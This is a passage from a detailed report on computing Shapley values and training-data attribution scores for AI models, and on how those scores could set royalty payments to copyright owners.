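Shen and colleagues propose a three-step correction. They first separate boundary from non-boundary validation examples by checking how mixed the labels of the five nearest training examples are. They then stretch the scores from each group to the spread they had before the noise. Finally, they add the same constant to every score to restore the original proportion of positive scores. The corrected values came much closer to the originals on the artificial data and on all six real datasets.

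However, the correction uses statistics from the clean validation set, and a company that has that set could base payments on the values calculated with it. Adding the constant can also result in payment to someone whose data contributed nothing, which violates the null player axiom. Shen and colleagues also recommend paying attention to class boundaries when designing the validation set, which a company could do before calculating any payments.

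### The Shapley Royalty Share

A validation set reflects somebody's judgement about what the model is for. Wang, Deng and colleagues instead measure contributions against the content that users chose. Their method, the Shapley Royalty Share, determined the payment to the four illustrators.

The utility of a set of copyright owners is the logarithm of the probability that a model trained on their data would generate the chosen content, given the user's prompt. Measuring utility relative to a public-domain model changes every utility by the same amount, so the Shapley values stay the same.

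The company then calculates each owner's Shapley value, φ_i, and turns the values into shares, counting negative ones as zero:

share_i = max(φ_i, 0) / Σ_j max(φ_j, 0)

Suppose a user buys a picture of a lighthouse. Adding a photo library's data makes the picture 8 times as likely as it is under the public-domain model, adding a painter's data makes it twice as likely, and adding both makes it 32 times as likely. In bits, these utilities are 3, 1 and 5. The library adds 3 bits if it joins first and 4 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, 3.5. The painter adds 1 or 2 bits, in the same order, so its value is 1.5. The library therefore gets 70% of the royalties and the painter gets 30%.

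Without the logarithm, the three sets would score 7, 1 and 31 above the public-domain model, and the Shapley values would be 18.5 and 12.5. The library's share would fall to about 60% and the painter's would rise to about 40%. Wang, Deng and colleagues can interpret the logarithm as the information about the picture that the owners' data supplied. They use it as a substitute for the revenue that each set of owners could have earned, which nobody knows. They admit that the efficiency axiom loses its meaning once the values become shares, and suggest that another semivalue might be suitable.

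The experiment with four painters started from a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion that had not been fine-tuned on the selected owners' pictures. The researchers repeated it with the logos of four brands, and averaged the shares over 20 pictures for each test. When a prompt asked for a mixture of painters' styles, the painters it named received the credit. In another test, the target images showed aquarium fish. The "owner" of aquarium fish pictures received the largest share, followed by the owners of pictures of other fish, aquatic mammals and furniture.

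The method also gave higher values to the owners of relevant text. When the target was a speech in Swedish from the European Parliament, the owner of the Parliament's proceedings had a high value and the other owners had values close to zero. When the target was text from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites with many programming questions, the owner of computer code from GitHub had the highest value.

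In all these tests, the most relevant source was obvious in advance. The tests are good evidence that the method can find that source, but they don't show whether a 70% share for it is more accurate than 60%.

The image results also depend on a rough estimate of probability. The researchers generated 20 new pictures from random noise with each model, then averaged the probability that the last step of each generation would have produced the chosen picture instead. With so few attempts, the result probably depends mostly on how close the nearest of the 20 is to the chosen picture, so the test may measure resemblance as much as likelihood. Shi and colleagues explicitly use resemblance as their utility. They measure how similar the final image is to the images a given set of contributors would produce, according to CLIP, a model that represents images as lists of numbers.

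Another experiment used prompts for Coca-Cola and DHL logos, which none of the four owners had supplied. The owners received nearly equal shares, which Wang, Deng and colleagues regard as right because no owner gets a disproportionate amount. But the shares always add up to 100%, so the owners still divide the whole payment even if their data had almost no effect. If their data made a logo 1% more likely, the data's total utility would be about 0.014 bits, yet they would receive as much as the four illustrators whose work supplied 3 bits. A company could pay less when the total contribution is small, but somebody would then have to set a price per bit.

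Likelihood doesn't measure quality either. If a user buys a portrait with six fingers on one hand, a model that would have drawn the hand correctly may get a lower utility, because it was less likely to produce that portrait.

Measuring likelihood or loss has the advantage that it can credit data for an output that doesn't copy it. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a Wikipedia text about a band, which GPT-4 rewrote in increasingly distant versions. The paper ranked about 320,000 training texts by their contribution to a small language model's performance on each version. For new stories on a similar topic, the original ranked about 142nd on average, while a keyword search placed it around 20,900th. The paper concludes that some owners deserve royalties even for outputs that don't closely resemble their work. However, a high rank doesn't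 show how large the royalty should be, and the test texts were written by GPT-4 rather than by the model being studied.

Additivity connects the two ways of measuring utility. If the validation set consisted of the outputs that users had bought, a contributor's value to the model would be the sum of that contributor's values for each output. The Shapley Royalty Share breaks this connection because it removes the negative values for each output and then converts the rest into percentages.

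### Negative values

Data can have a negative value without being poor. When Wang, Mittal and colleagues measured contributions to a mathematics text, general web pages had a positive value in the first few training steps, then a negative one, and finally a value near zero. Their explanation is that such pages teach the basics of a language and matter less as the model moves on to specialised topics. Values also depend on how well the data suits the test. European Parliament proceedings had a high value for the Swedish speech, but for a medical abstract, an owner with only the proceedings had a much lower value than one with a mix of parliamentary, legal and medical research text.

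Some negative values do indicate poor data. Wang, Mittal and colleagues found negative values for about 16% of the texts in a sample of the Pile, a large public dataset that its creators had already cleaned. A model trained without those texts needed around 25% fewer steps to reach the same loss. The researchers found that many of the texts were low-quality, but thought others might just differ from the validation data.

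A value of zero also doesn't reliably separate helpful examples from harmful ones. In *On the Inflation of KNN-Shapley Value*, Yang, Yue and colleagues (2024) studied a nearest-neighbour classifier on 10,000 short texts from SST-2, a dataset for judging whether a text is positive or negative in tone. They found 1,452 training examples with negative values, but another 4,548 had positive values and still made the classifier worse. Removing the examples with negative values raised the classifier's score from 0.727 to 0.816, and removing the other 4,548 as well raised it to 0.898.

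Yang and colleagues blame Shapley values' failure to identify many harmful examples on the tiny sets in the calculation, where almost any example can seem useful. They leave out sets below a minimum size, which reduced the average share of harmful examples that went undetected from 56% to 10% across nine datasets. Leaving out these sets also changes the utility function, much as the cut-offs that moved payments in Diehl and Wilson's experiment did.

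Charging contributors for negative values would follow the Shapley formula exactly, but it would be hard to defend. Contributors can't know what other people will supply or what users will ask for, and the company decided to train on their data. Paying nothing for negative values is more reasonable, but it leaves less for the other contributors. Suppose four contributors have values of 6, 3, 1 and −2, and the company has $8 to pay. If it counts the −2 as zero, the values add up to 10, so it must scale the other three payments down to $4.80, $2.40 and $0.80.

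Payments also depend on when a company removes negative values. If a contributor's value is 2 for one sale and −2 for the next, a company that removes negative values sale by sale pays for the first sale, while a company that adds up the month's values first pays nothing. Removing them sale by sale makes sense if each user's payment is meant for the people who helped with that output. If payments are based on the whole model, it makes more sense to add the values first and leave consistently harmful data out of the next model.

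### Revenue, usage or quality

*Remuneration for cultural content used by AI systems* (Farchy and Blain, 2025), a report for the French culture ministry's advisory council on copyright, separates three calculations. The first identifies the revenue that counts, the second decides what share of it goes to the cultural sector, and the third divides that share among works and their owners. Farchy and Blain think measures of contribution are most promising for the third.

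Copyright payments usually depend on revenue with a clear connection to the works. A cinema's sales of sweets, for example, don't count. Farchy and Blain would look for AI revenue where people use the models, including in applications that other companies build on them. A company that gives a service away would still have to pay if protected works matter to the service.

Revenue is a sensible basis for the size of the pot, but it may not be enough to decide how to divide the money. Suppose 80% of the questions to the model are about mathematics, but hospitals pay more per question and medicine brings in half the revenue. Weighting by usage gives Publisher A $7.40 and Publisher C $2.60, while weighting by revenue gives them $5 each. Usage is easier to apply when everyone pays the same subscription, but it counts a trivial question as much as an important one. A quality measure could give more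 weight to correct or useful answers, although somebody would have to judge them. Image libraries such as Shutterstock avoid such judgments by paying per training image, regardless of quality.

Farchy and Blain describe a Swiss calculation that combines revenue with usage. A consulting firm led by the economist Ernst Fehr estimated what Google owed the press for using its content in search results. It started with 1 billion Swiss francs of revenue and took the 55% connected with searches for news. An experiment suggested that 70% of those users would not have used the service without press content, and the firm gave publishers 40% of the resulting amount, or 154 million francs. Farchy and Blain consider the method and the percentages open to dispute, but each assumption is visible and the parties can argue about it.

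Farchy and Blain prefer to set the overall share using rates that depend on what a model is for. Companies would pay a basic rate for general-purpose models, a higher rate for specialised cultural models, and the highest rate for models whose outputs compete with human works. The highest rate reflects the harm to human creators as well as the contribution their works made. Farchy and Blain reject separate prices for pre-training and fine-tuning data, because a company could buy data at the lower price and use it for the more valuable purpose.

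### Who should choose the utility function

The AI company knows the most about its product, but it could choose a function that lowers its payments or favours certain contributors. Contributors also have conflicting interests, since Publisher A would gain from more mathematics in the test and Publisher C from more medicine. If users' purchases determine what contributions are measured against, as in the Shapley Royalty Share, nobody has to choose test questions, but someone must still decide whether to use the logarithm, how to treat negative values and how much money to share out.

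Diehl and Wilson argue that the axioms have practical legitimacy only if the people affected agree on how to define and score the alternatives. They suggest a traceable record of how the company built the utility function, a process for reaching consensus, or rules for each industry. The parties could also fix the function before anyone sees the scores, which would make it harder to choose a function for the scores it produces.

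An agreement would also have to cover what the function leaves out. Tamine and colleagues give the example of a language model whose developer wants it to be both helpful and harmless. If ν is the weight on helpfulness, a contributor's value is ν times their value for helpfulness plus (1 − ν) times their value for harmlessness. If ν is 1, a contributor earns nothing for making the model more harmless.

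The parties could calculate payments under several reasonable functions before choosing one, to see how much money depends on the choice. Researchers often skip this comparison, probably because even one such valuation, as Diehl and Wilson note, takes a lot of computation.

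## The cost of computing contributions for large models

Once the parties have agreed on a utility function, calculating payments from exact Shapley values for 20 contributors requires training 2^20, or 1,048,576, models, one for each combination of contributors. If each model took an hour to train on a single machine, the work would take almost 120 years, and large language models take far longer than an hour.

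For an arbitrary utility function, calculating one contributor's exact value requires knowing the utility of every combination of contributors, because the formula gives each combination some weight. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the exact calculation as NP-hard, which means that a method that was fast in every case would also quickly solve thousands of other problems for which no fast method is known. Faster methods therefore give approximate values or replace the original game with an easier one.

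### Sampling random orders

Monte Carlo sampling averages a contributor's marginal contributions over randomly chosen orders instead of all possible orders. A thousand orders of 20 contributors still require training up to 20,000 models, because each order adds the contributors one at a time.

It is possible to put a limit on the error. Suppose every utility lies between 0 and 1 and extra data never lowers it. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, all n estimates will be within ε of the true Shapley values with a probability of at least 1 − δ if the number of orders, m, satisfies

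m ≥ ln(2n/δ) / (2ε²)

With 20 contributors, sampling 1,000 orders guarantees an error of no more than about 0.058 with 95% probability. This guarantee is weak because the 20 values add up to at most 1, so they average no more than 0.05. Guaranteeing an error below 0.005, a tenth of that average, would take almost 134,000 orders and up to 2.7 million training runs, which is more than the exact calculation needs. Real errors are usually smaller than the guarantee, because a contributor's marginal contributions rarely vary across the whole range. Sampling also becomes more attractive as the number of contributors grows, because each new contributor doubles the number of combinations, while the number of orders needed for a given guarantee rises only with the logarithm of the number of contributors.

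Truncated Monte Carlo, which Ghorbani and Zou introduced, stops partway through each order. As Sun and colleagues explain, data that joins late usually changes the score very little, so the method counts the remaining contributions as zero once the changes become negligible. This avoids training on the largest sets. But in the order A, B, C from the archive example, B's newspapers add nothing to A's, and a method that stopped there would give C no credit for the 6 points that the court transcripts add. Stopping only when the score is close to the full model's avoids this mistake.

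### Easier games

Exact values are cheap if the model is a nearest-neighbour classifier. Take the simplest version, which copies the label of the closest training example, and let the utility be 1 if that label is right and 0 if it is wrong. Jia and colleagues showed that an analyst can sort the training examples by distance and then work from the farthest to the closest:

φ_i = φ_(i+1) + (c_i − c_(i+1)) / i

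Here i is an example's rank from closest to farthest, and c_i is 1 if its label is right and 0 if it is wrong. The farthest of N examples has the value c_N / N. Suppose the labels of four examples, from closest to farthest, are right, wrong, right and wrong. The farthest example is worth 0, the next 0 + 1/3 = 0.33, the next 0.33 − 1/2 = −0.17, and the closest −0.17 + 1 = 0.83. These values add up to 1, the utility of the full set.

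A computer can do this sorting in seconds for a million examples. But to use the method for a language model, a company would have to act as if the model copied its answers from the most similar documents. Wang, Mittal and colleagues object that values calculated this way describe a different learning process and may not reflect what the data contributed to the real model.

Counting owners instead of documents also shrinks the calculation. A million articles from 20 publishers then make a game with 20 players, though that still has over a million combinations. Grouping can also change the payments. If the two newspaper archives had a single owner, that owner would receive $7 and C would receive $5. As separate owners, A and B receive $6.67 between them.

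Sun and colleagues divide the examples into groups and value individual examples one group at a time. They treat each example in that group as a player and each of the other groups as a single player. With 100 examples in ten groups of ten, each calculation has 19 players and 524,288 combinations, compared with about 10^30 combinations for 100 separate players. The idea comes from the Owen value, a variant of the Shapley value for players who belong to groups, so the results generally differ from the Shapley values calculated with every example as a separate player.

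### Learning to predict the values

Payment per output requires further computation, because each new output has its own utility function and therefore its own Shapley values. Fast-DataShapley, the main method in Sun and colleagues' paper, trains a second neural network, called an explainer, to predict these values. The explainer takes an input and the model's answer and returns a value for every contributor at once.

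The explainer can be trained without true Shapley values, because Shapley values are also the solution to a fitting problem. The problem is to give each contributor one fixed score so that the scores of any set's members add up to that set's utility. Usually no list of scores fits every set. Under a particular weighting of the errors, the Shapley values are the best fit among all lists that add up to the utility of the full set. For the three archives, the scores 3.33, 3.33 and 5.33 come closest to the utilities of the single archives and the pairs.

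At each step, the researchers pick a random image and a random set of contributors, train a model on that set and record its confidence in the answer. They then adjust the explainer so that its values for the set's members come closer to the gain in confidence. To save time, they can stop training these smaller models after a few passes through the data.

On several image datasets, Fast-DataShapley performed 2.5 to 13.1 times as well as competing methods on a measure that Sun and colleagues designed. The shortcuts made training the explainer more than 100 times faster. Once trained, the explainer estimates each contributor's share in a new output almost immediately. But it produces one value for each contributor on a fixed list, so adding a contributor would normally require more training. The experiments also covered only image classifiers, not models that generate text or pictures.

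### When there are many owners

With enough owners, it may be possible to skip the combinations altogether. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, follow one owner's dataset as the number of other owners grows. They prove that its Shapley value approaches a simple expression:

φ_i ≈ n_i × c_i × H / (I × n̄)

I is the number of owners, n_i is the size of this owner's dataset and n̄ is the average size. H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(I − 1). The factor c_i measures how far the dataset differs from the typical data in ways that affect utility.

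The sum H comes from averaging over sets of different sizes. When an owner joins k others, the new data makes up roughly n_i / (k × n̄) of the total, so its effect shrinks in proportion to 1/k. If c_i is 1, a dataset of average size is worth about 0.052 among 100 owners and 0.0075 among 1,000. The approximation's error shrinks in proportion to 1/I and the value in proportion to (log I)/I, so the error relative to the payment shrinks only slowly, in proportion to 1/log I.

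The same result gives a test for other estimators. An error that seems small with ten owners can exceed an owner's whole payment with 1,000, so Tamine and colleagues require the error to shrink faster than (log I)/I, where I is the number of owners. Standard sampling meets this condition if the analyst increases the number of samples enough as I grows.

The proof assumes that the other owners are independent draws from one population and that no dataset exceeds a fixed size. It also assumes that utility depends smoothly on the mix of data and not on the amount, so a model trained on a thousand documents would be as good as one trained on a billion with the same mix. This is implausible for language models, which generally improve with more data, so the expression is more useful for checking estimators than for setting royalties.

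### Valuing each step of one training run

In-Run Data Shapley, the method that Wang, Mittal and colleagues used to rank 320,000 texts, needs no retraining. It treats each training step as a separate game in which the players are the batch of examples used in that step and the utility is the fall in validation loss. Because the Shapley value is additive, an example's values can be added up across all the steps.

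A single step changes the parameters very little, so a straight-line estimate of the fall in loss is usually close. It gives the following value for a training example z:

φ_z ≈ Σ_t η_t × [ ∇ℓ(w_t, x) · ∇ℓ(w_t, z) ]

The sum covers the steps whose batch included z. The learning rate η_t sets the size of step t, w_t is the parameters before that step, and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on the validation example x or on z. The dot multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds the results. Suppose a model has two parameters, the learning rate is 0.1 and the validation gradient is (2, 1). A step on a document with the gradient (1, 1) adds 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3 to that document's sum, and a step on one with the gradient (−1, 1) adds 0.1 × (−2 + 1) = −0.1.

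Calculating a separate gradient for every document would be very slow. Wang, Mittal and colleagues avoid this with a method they call the "ghost dot-product". In a simple layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, each gradient has a million entries, but every entry is one of 1,000 input values multiplied by one of 1,000 output gradients. The dot product of two such gradients is therefore the dot product of their input values multiplied by the dot product of their output gradients. These vectors have only 1,000 entries each, and training already computes them.

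As a result, the method runs at almost the same speed as ordinary training. A second-order version, which accounts for the curvature of the loss and for similar examples in the same batch, takes about twice as long as ordinary training. On GPT-2, the straight-line estimate of the change in loss was generally within 10% of the true figure, and the second-order estimate was within 4%. The largest model in the study, GPT-2 small, has 124 million parameters and took about four days to train on one Nvidia A100 processor.

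In-Run Data Shapley needs less computation because it measures something different from the original Shapley value. The original compares models trained from the start on data from different sets of contributors. In-Run Data Shapley follows the one model that the company actually trained and, at each step, estimates how the loss would have changed if only some of the batch had counted. The parameters at that step already reflect everyone's earlier data, so the method doesn't measure how the later steps would have gone if a contributor had never taken part.

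This could affect the two newspaper archives. If the model trained on A's archive first, it might learn little from B's similar articles, and A would get most of the credit instead of an equal share. Mixing the archives at random during training would reduce the problem. With the straight-line version, the choice of semivalue also makes no difference within a step. An example adds the same amount to every subset of its batch, so its Shapley value, Banzhaf value and leave-one-out score are equal.

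*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out that the validation data must be available before training starts. A company could value data against a fixed test, but not directly against a picture that a user buys six months later. Wang, Mittal and colleagues suggest saving copies of the model during training and using them to approximate the values afterwards.

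The ghost calculation also assumes plain gradient descent, but most developers use Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's change using a record of past gradients. Ding and colleagues found that scores based on plain gradient descent had a correlation as low as 0.11 with contributions under Adam. Their adapted version accounts for the rescaling, and training with it runs at about 95% of normal speed.

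Ding and colleagues also calculated retraining-based values for the same data under both optimisers, and the two sets of values had a correlation of only 0.058. They conclude that a document's value depends on how the company trains the model. But some of the disagreement may be noise, since Wang and Jia found that Shapley rankings barely agreed even when only the random numbers in training changed.

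### Influence functions and the Hessian

Influence functions, used here to estimate the effect of removing one training example, work from the finished model, so they can score outputs that users request after training. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, give the usual formula:

influence(z, x) = g_x · (H⁻¹ g_z)

Here g_z is the gradient for the training example and g_x is the gradient for the output. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that shows how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Its inverse gives more weight to flat directions, where the parameters can move further before the loss on other examples rises much. Suppose the two gradients are (2, 1) and (1, 1), and the curvature is 10 for the first parameter and 1 for the second. The score is then 2/10 + 1/1 = 1.2, mostly from the second parameter, whereas it would be 2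 + 1 = 3 without the Hessian.

For a model with 8 billion parameters, the Hessian would have 64 quintillion entries. It may also have no inverse, because the loss can be completely flat in some directions. Researchers usually replace it with an approximation whose curvature is never negative, then add a small constant to the curvature in every direction, a step called damping (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026, *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*).

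EK-FAC makes this approximation small enough to compute. It treats each layer separately and builds the layer's curvature from two much smaller tables, one describing the layer's inputs and the other describing the gradients of its outputs. It then corrects the curvature in each direction using gradients from the model. The method ignores interactions between layers, which is one tradeoff of avoiding the full Hessian.

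EK-FAC still needs the gradient of every training example. One gradient for an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes, too much to store for a whole corpus, so EK-FAC has to recalculate every gradient for each new batch of outputs. Choe and colleagues estimated that scoring 256 outputs against one billion tokens would take 11,300 hours on an A100 GPU. At their quoted price of $4 an hour, that is about $45,000, or $177 per output.

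Even a perfect influence function would estimate the leave-one-out score, not the Shapley value, so it would undervalue similar work just as that score does. Adding up the scores of all the articles in A's newspaper archive doesn't solve this, because B's near-identical archive stays in the training data for every calculation.

### Compressing the gradients

A company could avoid most of the recalculation by storing a short summary of each gradient. TRAK multiplies every gradient by a table of random numbers, which reduces billions of entries to a few thousand. These random projections approximately preserve dot products, so the company can compare the summaries instead of the original gradients. However, TRAK usually needs several trained models for good results, and reducing 8 billion entries to about 4,000 would take a 128-terabyte table of random numbers.

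LoGra, a method from Choe and colleagues, uses the same structure as the ghost dot-product. It compresses a layer's inputs and output gradients separately before combining them, so it never creates the full gradient. Its tables take up about 1 gigabyte instead of 128 terabytes. TRAK and LoGra both take their gradients from the trained model, so a company could change the scores by altering the model.

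With Llama 3 8B, Meta's 8-billion-parameter language model, LoGra stored summaries for one billion tokens in 3.5 terabytes. It then compared outputs with training examples about 6,500 times as fast as EK-FAC. At that speed and the same price, scoring an output costs around three cents if the company processes 256 outputs together. Preparing the summaries takes about 59 hours and costs about $240, but the company only has to do this once for each model.

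However, Llama 3's full training set had 15 trillion tokens, 15,000 times as many. If storage and cost rose in proportion, the summaries would fill 52 petabytes and scoring a single output would cost about $400. No company would spend that much to divide the revenue from a picture sold for one dollar. It could instead score a small sample of its outputs, or search for likely documents first and score only those. Choe and colleagues warn that searching by shared words could miss influential documents that use different words.

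Later work has reduced the storage considerably. Heo and colleagues choose the directions in which training gradients vary most, after adjusting for curvature. They record only whether each gradient is positive or negative in each direction, plus one shared scale for each part of the network. For a model with 32 billion parameters, this shrank a gradient from 62.4 gigabytes to about 116 kilobytes. Processing one example took a quarter of a second on a single Nvidia B200. In some tests, the method matched earlier ones that used more than 100 times as much storage.

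### The largest models and corpora

Among the studies considered here, Chang and colleagues' comparison of influence with keyword search used the largest corpus. Their method, TrackStar, scored all 160 billion tokens of the training data for an 8-billion-parameter model. It stored 65,536 numbers for each of 365 million passages, which took up 87 terabytes. Storing more numbers per passage would probably have helped, since doing so was still improving the results for this model, but the researchers had reached their memory limit.

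TrackStar also divides every gradient by its length, so that long or unusual passages don't dominate the rankings. This improved the results considerably, but it removes information about the size of an effect, which a company would need in order to pay in proportion to contribution.

*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the speed and memory use of gradient comparison and EK-FAC on models with up to 110 billion parameters, using four Nvidia H200 processors. The test used 512 sequences of 512 tokens each, about as much text as two or three novels. *STRIDE* (2026) estimates influence from the effects of changing subsets of the data. Its largest test used a 1.38-billion-parameter model trained on 18.2 billion tokens, and 256 subsets of the data to check the scores.

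| Work | Largest model (parameters) | Data used with it |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Mittal and colleagues | 124 million | About 10 billion tokens |
| *STRIDE* | 1.38 billion | 18.2 billion tokens |
| Choe and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 billion tokens |
| Chang and colleagues | 8 billion | 160 billion tokens |
| Heo and colleagues | 32 billion | Examples from a fine-tuning dataset |
| Liu and colleagues | 110 billion | About 262,000 tokens |

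None of these studies combines a very large model with its full training data, and even Chang and colleagues' corpus is only about 1% the size of Llama 3's. Cost now seems to be a bigger obstacle than method, since the work can be spread over many machines. At the speed Heo and colleagues report, and assuming examples of similar length, 365 million examples would take about 25,000 processor-hours and 42 terabytes for the 32-billion-parameter model, which a large AI company could afford.

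Checking the scores is harder to scale up. Heo and colleagues retrained GPT-2 to test their method, but for the larger models they had to use EK-FAC's rankings as the reference. *Under the Influence* (2026) examines the separate question of accuracy by training models with and without texts that have a chosen property.

### Models that generate their own training data

All these methods assume that removing one contributor's data leaves the rest of the training data unchanged. This is not true of reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own answers and the reward each one receives. If a contributor's example changes the model early on, the model will produce different answers later and train on those.

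*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes two ways of removing an example's effect. Replay keeps the later training data unchanged, while intervention lets the changed model generate new data from that point on. Intervention is closer to what people usually mean by the example's contribution.

The contribution measured by replay and the actual contribution can have opposite signs. Suppose a programmer's feedback makes a coding model practise more carefully, raising the chance of a useful practice answer from 40% to 80%. The final model scores 10 after useful practice and 5 after poor practice, but the feedback also has a side effect that lowers either score by 1 point. Replay keeps the practice answers fixed, so the feedback appears to lower the score by 1 point. But the expected score is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 = 8 with the feedback and 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7 without it.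 The programmer would earn nothing under replay despite raising the expected score by 1 point.

Rege's general formula also adds the average replay effect to a correction for the change in what data the model is likely to generate. In the example, the average replay effect is −1 and the correction is +2.

Better records of the original run may not reveal the correction. Suppose the model would have produced useful practice answers 80% of the time even without the feedback. The records and every replay would look the same, but the feedback's true contribution would be −1 instead of +1. Rege proves that even an analyst who knows how likely every possible continuation was in the original run, and how the changed model would respond to each one, cannot in general calculate the contribution from that information.

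Important exceptions fall into what Rege calls the action-only class, where the model affects future data only through its own choices, and the tasks and rewards don't otherwise depend on it. The company can then calculate how likely the changed model would have been to make each recorded choice, and give more weight to the continuations that would have become more likely. To do this, the company must know its own training rule, and the original model must have had some chance of producing every continuation that the changed model could produce.

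Reinforcement learning on a fixed list of mathematics problems with an automatic checker could meet these conditions. Training on conversations with users is less likely to meet them, because people may change what they ask as the model changes. Even where the method applies, it multiplies probability ratios over every later choice, so in a long run a few recorded continuations could get almost all the weight.

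Replay is also more accurate when the learning rate is small. If the model's choices stay random enough, the gap shrinks with the square of the learning rate, so halving the rate cuts the gap to about a quarter. A company can also let the data respond for a limited number of rounds and then hold its behaviour fixed. Rege bounds the error from ignoring the later rounds.

Rege's theorem covers what a company can learn from the records of a finished training run. The company could still measure the contribution by going back to the point where the feedback arrived and training again without it, preferably several times to average out chance. For a large model, this means doing the retraining that the gradient methods were meant to avoid. Rege demonstrates the reversal of signs in a two-round problem with two possible choices, so the size of the gap for a commercial language model is still unclear.

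## How accurate the scores are and what payment rule they support

A fast attribution score predicts what would have happened if the company had trained the model on different data. Researchers can test these predictions by training on different data, at least with small models. The accuracy they find limits the choice of payment rule, because paying by the exact size of a score requires more accurate scores than paying everyone whose work is on a list of influential works.

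### Checking a score by retraining

The standard test of attribution accuracy is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers draw many random subsets of the training data, often half of it, and train a new model on each. For a given output, they add up the attribution scores of the works in each subset. If the scores are accurate, subsets with higher totals should give models that are more likely to produce that output. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these totals and how likely each model actually is to produce the output, averaged over many outputs.

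Deng and colleagues ran this kind of test on two models that write music as sequences of notes, one trained on 5,000 pieces of piano music and the other on 28,000 pieces transcribed from pop songs. TRAK and LoGra, the two methods that compress gradients, had correlations of 0.30 and 0.35 on the piano music and 0.37 and 0.41 on the pop songs. Random scores had correlations near zero. The scores therefore contain information about causal contribution but are far from exact.

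Three programs that measure musical similarity did much worse on the pop songs, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.07. Listeners who rated pairs of pieces largely agreed with the one program the researchers compared them with, so the low correlations weren't simply due to poor measurement of resemblance. Deng and colleagues also removed training pieces that had high LoGra scores but didn't resemble the output. A model retrained without them was less likely to produce that output than one retrained without randomly chosen pieces. A royalty based on resemblance would have paid the owners of the high-scoring pieces very little.

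The test has a weakness when works overlap. *Bergson* (2026), which describes a software library for data attribution, assumes that removing a group of examples has roughly the same effect as the sum of removing each one alone. This assumption fails for the two newspaper archives, so even perfect leave-one-out scores would not predict the loss from removing both. Large web datasets contain plenty of redundant and distracting text, and *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), which changed one property of a text collection at a time, found that both lowered the accuracy of attribution.

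Another problem is that the test can take hundreds of training runs. For large models, Bergson's developers offer a substitute that checks whether a method can find the training texts that logically imply a given fact. Other researchers retrain for only a few outputs. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) used four generated passages and, for each, retrained without the 20, 50 or 100 highest-scoring training texts. Removing the texts chosen by its method made the passages less likely than removing those chosen by keyword search or TrackStar. This is good evidence that the method finds influential texts, but four passages are too few to show how accurately it would divide payments among thousands of authors.

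A rank correlation also can't detect scores that are all too large or all too small. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) report in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that influence functions with an approximate Hessian often predict the order of effects well but get their size wrong by a large factor. They propose a correction that requires no retraining and compares the approximation with the true curvature in a sample of directions. A company that pays a fixed price per point would need a correction like this.

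### Results that change between training runs

Random variation between training runs can hide the effect of removing one work, as it did in Wang and Jia's comparison of data values. Mlodozeniec and colleagues studied this with a small neural network that predicts the strength of concrete. The leave-one-out correlation between predictions and individual retrained models was close to zero, but it approached 0.9 when they averaged over hundreds of training runs. They attribute the low correlation to noise rather than a flaw in the leave-one-out method.

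Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, calculate how much this noise lowers the measured accuracy of a method:

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

R is the number of models trained on each subset. The noise-to-signal ratio λ is the variance caused by randomness in training, divided by the variance caused by changing the data. In the experiments, the median λ was 3.43 for an image classifier, 0.39 for GPT-2 and 0.19 for a language model that matches questions with answers. With one training run per subset, even a perfect method would get a correlation of only 0.48 on the image classifier and 0.85 on GPT-2. Five runs per subset would raise the image classifier's correlation to 0.77.

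Researchers can estimate the noise from as few as two runs per subset, since any difference between those runs must come from randomness in training. Subtracting this noise lets them reproduce the result of the usual five-run test with two to five times fewer training runs. This measures a method's accuracy better but doesn't improve the scores a company would use for payment.

Randomness in training also raises the question of what a payment should reward. Most tests measure how a work affects the average result over many training runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues show that some examples hardly change the average but strongly affect how much the results vary. When they ranked random subsets of training data by each effect, the top tenths of the two rankings shared only 8% of their members for the concrete data and 11% for handwritten digits. If payments follow the average, a contributor whose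 data makes training more reliable could earn almost nothing.

A company could instead pay for what a work did to the one model it sells. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) estimates this effect by calculating a gradient through the entire training process. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) reports that tests have shown this method to predict the effect of removing data almost perfectly. However, each output needs its own calculation, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. Contributors would also gain or lose from chance events during that model's training.

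An example's influence also depends on when the model sees it during training. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* measured this in a 410-million-parameter language model trained on 1% of the Pile. Examples had a very large influence for a brief period at the start, then a small influence for a long time, which rose gradually towards the end. Early examples lose influence when similar ones come later, because the model would have learned the same thing anyway. To check this pattern, the researchers selected better data only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000, and the model did almost as well as when they selected data throughout.

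Two identical songs could therefore receive different payments because the company used one at the start of training and the other in the middle. Influence functions give both songs the same score, since they depend only on the finished model. Equal scores describe that training run less accurately, but they may be fairer, because neither songwriter chose when the company would use the song. Equal pay is also in the spirit of the symmetry axiom.

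Scores for groups seem to be somewhat more stable than scores for single items. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) studied models that learn from artificial datasets to make predictions from tables. Adding up scores by the process that generated each dataset raised stability across training runs from 0.85 to 0.91 for influence functions and from 0.78 to 0.84 for TRAK. Paying by catalogue instead of by song might make payments more stable in the same way. But two methods can each be stable and still give different top contributors.

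### Fixed fees, shares and the top-k rule

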